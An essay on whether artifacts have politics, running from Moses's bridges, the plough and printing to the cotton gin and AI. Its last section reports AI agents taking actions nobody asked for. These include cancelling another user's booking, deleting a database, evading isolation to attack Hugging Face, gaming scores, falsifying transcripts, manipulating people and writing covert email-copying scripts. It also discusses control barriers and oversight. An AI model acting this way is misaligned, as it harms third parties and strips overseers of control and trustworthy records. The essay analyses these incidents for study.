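Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (Daedalus, 1980) is the classic attack on the idea that technology is neutral. Its most famous example is Robert Moses, who directed public building around New York for decades. Moses built about 200 low overpasses above the Long Island parkways, which led to parks and beaches. Winner argued that Moses built them low to keep out buses, and with them poor and black New Yorkers, who seldom owned cars.

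In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), Bernward Joerges traced the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relies on two interviews. The engineer Sidney Shapiro said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. The planner Lee Koppelman remembered measuring one with a yardstick and finding 11 feet of clearance at the kerb. Joerges found no earlier source for the motive. He also found that people could reach Long Island's beaches by other roads, and that parkways across the United States barred buses and lorries, with one apparent exception near Washington. Moses could therefore hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to.

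Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, later compared 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 from the same period on other parkways and found Moses's substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. He first published the work in 2017, and Bunk republished it as *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports that Moses's bridges averaged 107.6 inches eastbound, or about 9 feet, and that four were under 8 feet. Campanella agrees with Joerges that the ban on buses was normal and had nothing to do with race.

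His measurements make Shapiro's account of the motive more credible, but they do not show that the bridges had an effect. If a rule already kept buses off the road, higher bridges would not have let more of them through. On this reading, the design expressed a value but made little difference, which counts against the moral version of the claim and for the causal one. But Shapiro told Caro that a law is easier to change than a bridge. If New York had lifted the ban in 1970, the bridges would have begun to matter. When a rule and a physical barrier block the same people, removing only one has no effect, so an observer may wrongly conclude that the one removed never did anything.

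The story also changed as people retold it. Joerges quotes a former assistant whose version turned Moses into an architect and the parkways into the only way to the beach.

### Technologies that favour some arrangements of power

Winner also cites Cyrus McCormick II, who spent $500,000 in the 1880s on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines produced worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then he had used them to break the moulders' union. This shows that machines can serve political ends, but the political act was McCormick's decision to buy them. Another owner with no union to break could have installed the same machines.

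The mechanical tomato harvester is a better example for Winner because nobody planned the result. Researchers at the University of California developed it to save labour. It cost over $50,000, which only large farms could recover, and the number of Californian tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. A defender of the use claim can answer that small growers might have shared machines, but they lacked the organisation and credit to do so, while large farms only had to order one.

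Winner also argued that some technologies require a particular arrangement of power, or at least fit one much better than others. An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command, while solar panels fit decentralised ownership but do not require it. Winner distinguished the arrangements inside a technical system from those in the society around it. A ship needs a captain in a storm, but this does not require the country it belongs to to be a dictatorship. Such examples do not support Winner's fear that nuclear power would endanger democracy, and France has since remained a democracy while producing most of its electricity in nuclear plants for decades.

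### Determinism and its limits

In "Do Machines Make History?" (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner divided technological determinism into two claims. The first is that technologies appear in a largely fixed order. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time, and inventors rarely skip stages. A useful steam engine, for example, needs both knowledge of steam and an industry that can cast large iron cylinders accurately. The second is that production technology shapes society by determining which skills employers need and how closely they must supervise the work.

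Heilbroner accepted only a mild form of technological determinism. He thought it applied most strongly in one period of history, when capitalism had released technical change and governments had not yet learned to guide it. If he was right, how far technology determines society depends on institutions.

In 1962, the historian Lynn White traced feudal society to a single device, the stirrup. Stirrups reached the Franks, who ruled much of western Europe, in the early eighth century. On White's account, stirrups held a rider so firmly that he could strike with a lance with the whole weight of the horse behind it. Such cavalry was expensive, so the Frankish ruler Charles Martel seized church land and granted it to warriors in return for mounted service. White argued that feudal society grew out of these grants.

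In 1963, Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked Lynn White's argument that the stirrup led to heavy cavalry and feudalism. *Technological determinism*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes their complaint about conclusions drawn from "scanty evidence about the progress of technology". They mainly objected that the stirrup could not by itself explain the changes it made possible. White himself had written that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups but kept fighting on foot, so stirrups were not enough to produce heavy cavalry or feudalism. Later historians have also dated the massed charge with the lance held under the arm to around 1100, more than three centuries after Charles Martel. White was not a strict determinist, however. He wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter."

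### How cyclists settled on the bicycle

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker went further in 1984, arguing that society shapes even the design of a technology. They studied the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and dangerous, while women and older men considered it unsafe. These groups disagreed about what made a bicycle good, so no design could be best for all of them. The low bicycle with a chain and two equal wheels took from 1879 to 1898 to become the standard design.

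Makers of air-filled tyres first offered them as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not mind, and many people found the tyres ridiculous. Then riders using them began to win races. Pinch and Bijker argue that the air tyre came to mean a way to go faster, and that this change in meaning ended the dispute over it. But while cyclists could choose whether speed mattered to them, they could not choose which tyre was faster, and anybody who raced on the old tyres lost.

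### Dafoe's argument from competition

The political scientist Allan Dafoe applied the same reasoning to whole societies in a 2015 article, "On Technological Determinism". Historians who study one invention closely find people with ideas and interests who could have decided otherwise, while those who study thousands of years find trends that hardly anyone chose, such as growth in energy use. Dafoe thinks both are right about the scale they study. He connects the two by proposing that people choose whether and how to use a technology, but their societies compete in war and trade. Societies whose choices give them an advantage grow, and the others copy them, submit to them or lose their resources. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, who by then worked at Google DeepMind, answered White's remark about the door by saying that military and economic competition forces people through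 it.

Societies are freer to refuse a technology in the short run than in the long run, and a calculation shows why. Suppose the societies that adopt it start with 10 percent of the world's output and grow one percentage point a year faster than those that refuse it. After ten years the adopters have about 11 percent. The refusers have lost almost nothing and may think that their decision was free. After a century the adopters have 23 percent, and after three centuries 69 percent. With an advantage of three points, they reach 68 percent within one century. Conquest and imitation would make the adopters' share grow faster.

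Competition favours whatever gives an advantage, even if it makes people worse off. In the valley from the earlier example, the farmers each had less food than the foragers, but there were ten times as many of them. A band of foragers that preferred its old life would have had trouble defending its land.

The mechanism does not cover features that confer no advantage, and a state that feels safe can refuse a useful technology for a long time. Christopher Bertram, who makes a similar argument in the Marxist tradition in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, therefore claims only that better technology raises a society's chance of survival. The advantage may also come slowly. Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect armies broadly but after a delay. Rivals can also agree to forgo a technology, as most states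 did when they banned biological weapons in 1972, although the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly kept a large programme.

The argument can also become circular. If we judge a technology advantageous because its adopters survived, no case can count against the argument. Testing it requires a measure of advantage that does not depend on who won, and societies that faced different amounts of competition. Japan is a popular example, but a disputed one. In the usual account, its rulers gave up firearms for swords in the seventeenth century, when few foreigners threatened them, and rearmed after American warships arrived in 1853. In a review that Joerges cites, the historian Conrad Totman says Japan never deliberately gave up the gun.

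### The evidence each version needs

Statistics cannot settle the moral version of the claim, because Pitt and Miller can agree on everything a bench does and still disagree about whether it carries a value. Design records can settle narrower questions, such as whether a city chose a bench on which nobody can sleep over another at the same price. If it did, the choice is hard to call neutral, even for someone who thinks the value lies in the officials rather than the bench.

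To judge the policy version, we have to compare how much different rules cost and how well they work. Suppose a million people own a device and 100 of them would cause serious harm with it each year. A law against misuse would deter half of them. Redesigning the device would stop 90 but cost each owner $20 a year. The redesign would prevent 40 more harms a year than the law and cost $20 million, so it is worthwhile if preventing one harm is worth more than $500,000. The answer depends on how many people misuse the device and how well the police can find them, and both may change as the device spreads. David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change when it is new and nobody knows its effects, and that by the time the harm is clear, people have built too much around it to change it easily.

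To test the causal version of the claim, researchers have to compare the same technology under different institutions, and different technologies under similar institutions. The claim gains support if outcomes vary more in the first comparison than in the second. Researchers also have to state the period they cover, since a society that refuses a technology for twenty years with little harm may be unable to refuse it for two hundred.

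## Testing the claim on earlier technologies

Researchers who can compare both technologies and institutions can put the results in a four-cell table to see whether a difference comes from the technology, the institutions, or the combination of the two.

### A table with invented numbers

Suppose we know how many adults in 100 could read in each of four countries, two with printing presses and two without. In one country of each pair the government licensed every book, and in the other anyone could publish. All the numbers are invented.

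| Adults per 100 who could read (invented) | Government licensed every book | Anyone could publish |
|---|---|---|
| No press | 10 | 15 |
| Press | 12 | 35 |

The press adds 2 readers per 100 under licensing, but 20 where anyone can publish. Freedom to publish adds 5 readers without a press and 23 with one. A country that gains both goes from 10 readers to 35. Of these 25 extra readers, the press alone accounts for 2 and freedom alone for 5. The other 18, which statisticians call the interaction, appear only when a country has both.

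A historian who studies only the free countries will attribute 20 readers to the press, while one who studies only the licensed countries will attribute 2. Averaging the two results attributes 11 of the 25 readers to the press and 14 to freedom. But the interaction between the press and freedom is so large that it makes little sense to ask which mattered more. If the bottom row had been 30 and 35, the press would have added 20 readers under either law, and the use claim would have failed for literacy.

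Historical cases rarely fill all four cells, and places that adopted a technology usually differed from non-adopters beforehand. A rich city was more likely to attract a printer and would probably have grown without one. Economists therefore look for an **instrument**, something that made some places more likely to adopt the technology but could not have affected the outcome in any other way. Nobody can prove the second condition, so critics usually challenge it first.

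### The plough and women's work

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough had shaped ideas about women's place in society. Farmers with hoes need little upper-body strength, and they can stop at any moment to look after a child. Ploughing needs a strong grip and often a team of animals, and it reduces the weeding that women and children usually did. Boserup argued that men therefore took over the fields, and that people came to regard the home as the natural place for women.

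Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested this in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* using the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 societies as they were before industrialisation. They matched these societies to the languages people speak today to estimate the share of each country's population whose ancestors used the plough. The table shows how much lower women's labour force participation is when everyone has such ancestors than when nobody does.

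| Comparison by Alesina and colleagues | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Between countries in 2000 | −12.4 |
| Between countries, with suitability for certain crops as the instrument | −21.6 |
| Between districts of the same country, from opinion surveys | −0.2, not distinguishable from zero |
| Between ethnic groups in the same district, from censuses in eight countries | −4.0 |
| Between daughters of immigrants in the United States, by father's country | −4.4 |
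| The same, married women only | −9.4 |

The average participation rate across countries was 51 percent, so a gap of 12 points is substantial. The near-zero result in the third row fits the theory poorly. Alesina and colleagues suggest that this is because a person's district does not reliably indicate her ancestry. The censuses, which record ethnicity directly, show an effect in six of the eight countries.

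The instrument relies on wheat, barley and rye benefiting more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do. Land's suitability for the first three crops strongly predicts plough use, while its suitability for sorghum and millet hardly does. If soil affected women's work only through the plough, suitability for sorghum and millet should make almost no difference to women's participation, about −3 points by the study's figures. Instead, it goes with participation 19 points higher. Soil or climate probably affects women's work in some other way too, and the study's statistical check points to the same problem. If we use only suitability for wheat, barley and rye, the estimate falls from 21.6 to about 14 points, close to the simple comparison between countries.

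The daughters of immigrants to the United States provide better evidence that the effect can outlast the plough. They all grew up under American laws and faced American employers, but those whose fathers came from countries with a history of plough farming worked less. Families who emigrate are not typical of their countries, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the pattern.

The plough lowered women's labour force participation among its users' distant descendants, an effect those users did not choose. Still, the effect depended on how much people used the plough. In Mongolia, where the census shows no effect, groups that had adopted the plough got only 6 to 15 percent of their food from farming. The effect was also reversible. Among American women aged 35 to 44, participation rose from 25 to 46 percent between 1950 and 1970, a larger change than the whole gap between plough and non-plough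 countries. Alesina and colleagues warn against concluding that only history matters.

### Cereals and the first states

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) argue in *The Origin of the State* that states arose where people depended on cereals, because cereals are easy to take. Grain ripens all at once, so farmers have to store it, and a tax collector can find it and carry it away. Cassava is harder to take because it can stay in the ground until somebody wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest. This differs from the usual account of the first states, in which farming produced a surplus of food that fed kings, soldiers and officials.

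On this account, a ruler doesn't need an existing surplus to tax, because the tax creates one. In the valley from the earlier example, 1,000 farmers grow 8,000 baskets of food, or eight each, and need all of it. Suppose a lord starts taking some of the grain, and hunger reduces the population to 800. The survivors farm the best land and grow 7,200 baskets, or nine each. The lord can now take one basket from every farmer each year without reducing the population further.

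Mayshar and colleagues also used the Ethnographic Atlas, which grades societies on five levels, from those with no authority above the village to large states. Their instrument for reliance on cereals is how many more calories the best cereal yields than the best root crop on a society's land. They estimate that relying on cereals raised a society by slightly more than one level, for example from a large chiefdom to a state. Once they controlled for reliance on cereals, the overall productivity of the land made no difference.

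However, land that favours cereals is usually also productive. The correlation between the two measures is nearly 0.8, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart using data from a single point in time. The movement of crops across the Atlantic after 1492 provides a better test. When maize and potatoes reached the Old World, and Old World crops reached the Americas, they changed the advantage of cereals by different amounts in different places. Mayshar and colleagues followed the territories of 159 modern countries at fifty-year intervals and found that hierarchies became more complex where the advantage of cereals grew, but not where the land merely became more productive.

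The evidence that taxation was the reason is weaker. It comes from only 56 societies, and in one version of the analysis the link with taxes is not statistically significant when societies are compared within continents. Mayshar and colleagues accept that cereals could have encouraged states to form in other ways, for example by requiring large common granaries that somebody had to manage.

The first farmers to sow barley did not choose to have a king, and where a good root crop was available, they could avoid having one by growing that crop instead. People could also change what a crop made possible. Potatoes were a staple in the large Inca empire, but Andean farmers froze and dried them, which let officials keep them for years in state warehouses alongside maize.

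### Printing in Europe and the Ottoman Empire

The spread of printing in Europe allows something close to a comparison between places with and without a technology under broadly similar institutions. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, reports that printers set up presses in about 200 of more than 1,000 cities between 1450 and 1500. He found that the cities with presses grew 60 percent faster over the following century than otherwise similar ones. He uses distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg built the first press, as an instrument for adoption. At first only a few men knew how to cast the type, and they carried the secret outwards from Mainz. Before printing arrived, cities closer to Mainz had not grown faster than others.

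Dittmar attributes the growth partly to cheap textbooks that taught merchants to calculate interest, profit shares and exchange rates. Books were heavy and spoiled in the damp, and carrying them about 360 kilometres raised their price by 20 percent, so people in the city where a book was printed benefited most. Ports gained more from printing than other cities did, even after he accounted for the separate advantages of a harbour and a press. The two advantages interacted, as in the invented table, because a merchant who could convert currencies profited more where foreign ships docked.

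Economists who study whole countries find much smaller effects. Gregory Clark found no sign that printing raised overall productivity, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr also considers the aggregate effect small. These findings are compatible with the city-level results. Cities of the time had more deaths than births, so they grew by attracting migrants, and printing cities may have gained some of theirs at the expense of other places.

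The same press could also operate in very different markets. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar follows more than 7,000 printing firms up to 1600 and treats the early deaths of owners as chance events that changed how much printers competed. After an owner died, the firm printed much less, but new printers moved into the city and competition there increased for a long time.

In the Ottoman Empire, Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. Yet İbrahim Müteferrika published the empire's first printed book in Turkish only in 1729, almost 280 years after Gutenberg's invention. Many histories attribute the delay to a 1485 decree in which Sultan Bayezid II supposedly banned printing on pain of death. In 2017 the historian Kathryn Schwartz showed that the evidence for this ban is poor. Nobody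 has produced the decree, and the story goes back to European writers.

The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin proposed in 2012 that the sultans depended on religious scholars to make their rule legitimate, and that cheap books would have weakened those scholars. They point out that the same rulers adopted cannon and muskets quickly, so a general dislike of European inventions can't explain the delay. Some historians instead stress weak demand, since few people could read and copyists supplied those who could. Arabic script also required several hundred different pieces of type. Müteferrika printed only 17 titles, although Orlin Sabev concluded from the inventory of Müteferrika's estate that well over half of the copies had sold.

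The Hebrew presses show that a simple lack of machines or know-how did not hold back Turkish printing. Whether rulers or low demand from readers did is unclear, because cheap books might have created more readers. Either way, the press alone did not determine when Ottoman Muslims would print. The case is less useful for judging how the press would have changed Ottoman society if Muslims had adopted it earlier, because there is no such case to observe.

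### The cotton gin and American slavery

The kind of cotton that grows in most of the American South has sticky green seeds, and a worker could separate only about a pound of fibre a day from the seeds by hand. With the gin that Eli Whitney built in 1793, one person could clean about 50 pounds. The American crop grew from roughly 3,000 bales in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860. Over the same period the number of enslaved people rose from 700,000 to nearly 4 million.

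The cotton gin caused only part of the increase in the enslaved population, which was already growing through births before 1793 and would have been much larger by 1860 in any case. The gin's effect is easier to see in where enslaved people lived and the prices their owners could sell them for. Slaveholders and traders forced about a million people to move from older states such as Virginia to the new cotton lands. Whitney's invention was one of several causes. British spinning mills created the demand for cotton, and the government took much of the land from Native Americans. The historian Angela Lakwete has shown that planters were already using other kinds of gin before Whitney's.

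The cotton gin saved labour in cleaning cotton but increased the demand for slaves, because workers still had to plant, weed and pick by hand. The more cotton a gin could clean, the more valuable their labour became to slaveholders.

After the Civil War ended slavery in 1865, southern farmers kept their cotton gins and by 1880 were growing more cotton than before the war, mostly with tenants and sharecroppers, who paid the landowner with part of the crop. Many of them lived in debt and under threat of violence, but nobody could sell them or their children. Cotton and the gin therefore did not require slavery, though they made forced labour more profitable wherever the law allowed it. When the war cut off American cotton in the early 1860s, Egyptian landowners expanded their own crop, and the economist Mohamed Saleh found that this increased slaveholding in the Egyptian countryside.

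The cotton gin therefore interacted strongly with slavery. Although slavery existed without the gin and cotton flourished without slavery, the gin and slavery together produced a slave economy much larger and richer than that of 1790.

### Firearms in Japan

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, presents Japan as proof that a society can abandon an advanced weapon. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family won control of the country, it put gunmaking under central supervision in 1607 and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin argues that the samurai, the hereditary warriors, disliked a weapon with which a peasant could kill a trained swordsman. He adds that Japan was hard to invade, so the samurai could favor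 swords without endangering the country.

Specialists on Japan mostly reject this. Conrad Totman argued that Japan had stopped fighting wars but had not given up guns. The government still required each lord to bring a set number of gunners if it called him to arms. David Howell has described how villagers kept large numbers of guns to drive boar and deer off their crops. Perrin's book is therefore poor evidence that Japan deliberately gave up guns.

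Japan still offers a useful, if more modest, comparison over time, because the weapon stayed much the same. Rival warlords adopted guns as fast as they could. Once the country had a government without serious rivals, rulers controlled who made guns and who could carry them, and for two centuries they felt little need to improve them. Japanese gunners were still using the matchlock in the 1840s, although European armies had replaced it by about 1700. When foreign warships threatened the country after 1853, Japanese lords rushed to buy modern rifles.

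### When users had most control

The claim that effects depend *mainly* on use does not hold as a general rule. The plough still affects people today in a way that nobody intended, and cereals gave rulers an opportunity that cassava did not. A narrower version does hold. Over a few decades, laws, markets and organisations often determine how large a technology's effects are and who benefits, but the technology changes which choices are cheap or profitable. The cotton gin fits this version best, since it raised the return on forced labour and the law determined whether anybody could collect that return.

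These cases also suggest that people have the most say when they act early. In 1784, nine years before Whitney's gin, Congress came within one vote of banning slavery after 1800 in all of its western territories, including land that later became part of the cotton belt. Nobody knows whether settlers would have obeyed, but the ban would have faced far fewer slaveholders there than any later ban.

By 1860 the enslaved population was worth about $3 billion to slaveholders, by a common estimate, and they went to war rather than risk losing that wealth. People therefore have more control over a technology while they can still reverse their investment in it. A lord who had bought matchlocks could leave them in a storehouse, but the farmers in the valley could not go back to foraging because there were too many of them.

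**Weak competition** also matters. The Ottoman Empire shows this better than Japan does because its sultans faced a choice about two technologies at once. Without cannon, the empire would soon have lost battles to neighbours that had them. It could go without Turkish printing for more than two centuries because any harm came slowly, as merchants missed new methods and readers could not find books they could afford.

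Six famous cases can't show how much each condition matters, and the conditions often occur together. For instance, early adopters have usually invested little. Users may also have control that other affected people lack, as when the planters who bought cotton gins had a great deal of choice while the people who picked the cotton had almost none.

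## Applying the claim to AI systems

Unlike a cotton gin, which did the same job for whoever turned the crank, the same AI system can behave very differently from one setting to another. This is because several groups of people decide what it does, and an AI agent decides part of it itself.

| Who or what decides | What they decide | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The user | What to ask for and whether to check the answer | Turkish pupils who practised maths with a chatbot |
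| The organisation that deploys the system | Its instructions, its access to other software and the checks on it | A tutoring version of the same chatbot |
| The developer | Which behaviour training rewards | An update that made ChatGPT flatter people |
| The system | The steps towards its goal | AI agents that broke into another company |
| Competition | How much caution a company or state can afford | Self-driving cars, and railways in 1914 |

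The first two rows describe use in the ordinary sense. If the use claim is true of AI, the factors in those rows should explain most of the differences in its effects.

### A plain chatbot and a tutor

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment in 2025 with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes the three groups. One practised maths with GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which looked similar but drew on advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only traditional resources such as textbooks. All three then took a test without help.

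KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils using a plain chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than pupils who worked alone, and those using a tutoring chatbot solved 127 percent more. On the test, however, the plain chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the pupils who had worked alone, while the tutoring group did about as well as them. A school that looked only at the practice results would have judged both chatbots successful.

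Most pupils with the plain chatbot just asked it for the answer. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time, and pupils copied its mistakes.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, and the pupils came from the same school system, so neither the model nor the institutions can explain the difference in test scores. This supports the causal version of the use claim, but it suggests that the choices of the people who set up the chatbot mattered more than those of the pupils. Most pupils took the shortcut when they had the choice, and changing the chatbot's instructions largely prevented the harm.

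GPT Tutor's instructions also included the correct solutions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of accuracy. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so pupils who copy from them would probably get more of their homework right but not learn more. The experiment covered only four sessions, too few to show whether pupils would learn more from a year with a good tutor than from a year with a textbook.

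### Behaviour set in training

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. The chatbot praised bad ideas and encouraged people in their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In May it explained that it had changed what training rewarded, partly by adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The usual tests and a trial with some users had gone well, although a few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

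The ChatGPT update was close to an experiment in which only the training changes and the users stay the same. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, who did not all start seeking praise at the same time. The excess flattery stopped when OpenAI restored the earlier version, whereas a warning would have reached only some users.

Users did contribute to the result by supplying the ratings. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. But a user who clicks thumbs-up is judging one answer, and OpenAI, not its users, decided to train a model on millions of such clicks.

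Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different lesson from flattery. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* mentions "AI psychosis", in which conversations with an agreeable chatbot seem to feed a person's delusions, as an effect that surprised most observers. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute such effects to complex interactions between a technology and people. This explanation is plausible for the delusions, which affect few users and depend on who those users are and how long they talk to the chatbot, but less so for the flattery, which OpenAI introduced and removed by changing the model.

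Narayanan and Kapoor's wider position goes back to *AI safety is not a model property*, which they published in March 2024 in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, then under an earlier name. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A model that writes a persuasive email, for instance, has no information about whether the sender is a shop or a swindler. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that it makes sense to put some safeguards in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the email, because the harm depends on facts that the model doesn't have. O'Keefe's position fits flattery better, because the developer can correct it for everyone at once.

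### Agents that took steps nobody asked for

An AI agent can act before anybody has read what it plans, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. The Indian Express' *We need to slow down* (2026) reports that an Australian asked an AI assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, to book a popular gym class. Without being told to, the assistant cancelled the reservation of another member, who had no part in any decision about the assistant. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe a company whose agent ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted the company's database and all its backups.

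The largest incident so far took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Unintended flaws in the test made some of their tasks impossible, and the agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. The investigators found that some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

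OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part, though many may never have seen the messages. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published report. The counts are therefore estimates, but the attack is not in doubt, since OpenAI and Hugging Face have both described it.

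Other tests have found unsanctioned behaviour. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* reports that in August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found models from Anthropic and OpenAI trying to manipulate people to achieve their goals. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 recorded actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, but a fair comparison would also need the number of test runs for each model.

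The same article cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Some of the increase may come from people paying closer attention, because the centre tracks incidents that people report and the attack on Hugging Face became news in the middle of that period.

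OpenAI's staff chose the test, the model and the barriers around it, but none of them chose the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, and the agents ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. The attack required both the agents and the weak barriers, because a chatbot behind the same barriers would not have attacked anyone, and sound barriers would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face. It therefore makes little sense to ask which mattered more, as with the printing press and the freedom to publish in the invented example.

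An agent's choice of steps may in turn result from its training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. *Hindustan Times* reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist hidden malicious instructions. If so, OpenAI caused the behaviour unintentionally. Confirming this would help developers prevent future cases, but it would not mean that anyone could have predicted this one.

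### Whether an agent is still a tool

In his 2024 book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari contrasts AI with knives and bombs, which do not decide whom to kill. He concludes that AI is an agent and not a tool. One of his examples is Facebook's algorithms, which promoted hateful posts about the Rohingya minority in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company's managers had asked for more user engagement, and the algorithms learned to increase it by provoking outrage.

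Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that AI agents "aren't just tools". He expects some to run with nobody controlling them or answering for them, and he compares living with them to domesticating animals. If such an agent caused harm, people could switch it off only if they could trace the harm to it, find the computers it runs on and had the power to shut them down. They could fail at any of these if the agent runs in a country that will not cooperate.

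Harari is right about agents by the definition in the first section, because a tool's user directs its operation and nobody directed the attack on Hugging Face. But this alone does not refute the use claim or clear anyone of responsibility. Dogs and cattle also choose their own actions, and the law has long made their owners pay for at least some of the damage the animals do. The campaigner Tristan Harris, quoted in *The Indian Express*, distinguishes AI that people can control as a tool from autonomous systems that they cannot control. If developers can build either kind, their choices partly determine whether an AI system is a tool.

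Narayanan and Kapoor think people stay in control by deciding what an AI agent can access. In their 2025 essay, they borrow several methods from computer security and engineering. An agent should have access only to what its task requires, its actions should be reversible where possible, and the system should stop automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. The gym's booking system, for example, could have refused to let one member's assistant cancel another member's place, whatever the assistant was trying to do.

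Narayanan and Kapoor applied this reasoning to the incidents in September 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They write that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI had not used them. Many security specialists agree and blame the companies for neglecting basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. They also argue that extra money will reduce the risk more if companies spend it on controlling agents than on alignment, which means making the model itself less likely to take harmful actions.

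They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as hacking. A year earlier, they wrote in their guide that control without alignment did not seem particularly hard, but they now call it an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment.

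The first admission matters most for the use claim. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. The attack harmed another company before OpenAI had released the model, so the claim was false in this case if "deploy" means to put a product into use. The claim could still hold if an internal test counts as deployment. But then every run of a model by its developer counts too, and the claim no longer implies that other people will have time to step in between development and harm.

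How well barriers work also depends on the number of agents and what they can do. Suppose an agent has one chance in 1,000 of finding a gap in the barriers around it. If 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70 percent, and if they can communicate, they can all use the gap it finds. Copies of one model are likely to try the same things, which lowers the figure, but agents that divide the work among themselves can raise it. More capable agents would each have a better chance. A company that keeps its barriers as they are will therefore gradually lose control as it runs more and better agents.

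Someone also has to notice when barriers fail. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, according to *Hindustan Times*. Narayanan and Kapoor still find some reassurance in the incident, because the agents were poor at hiding their traces and the public learned of their behaviour while they were far from causing serious harm. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is less reassured, and in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* she calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. This fits both views, because the agents did little damage to the record but had already begun to tamper with it. To tell which view is right, outsiders would need to know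 how often companies discover such tampering late or by accident.

### Effects that nobody chooses

Even well-controlled agents could have effects that neither users nor developers want. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concedes that if a person must approve everything an AI system does, either the person will usually approve without looking or the company will lose to a less careful rival. Suppose an agent needs 10 minutes for each task and a person needs 5 minutes to review it. Reviewing all 100 tasks in a batch adds 50 percent to the total time. Reviewing only the ten whose results nobody could undo adds 5 percent, which a company can more easily accept.

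The essay's main evidence against a race to the bottom is the self-driving car industry. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, moved ahead of its rivals. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to success, and that regulation usually ends such races by making companies bear the cost of their accidents. But a car crash happens in public and a city can take the cars off its roads, whereas an AI company's internal test may harm somebody in another country before any regulator knows about the test. The essay also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to keep up with rivals may be strongest.

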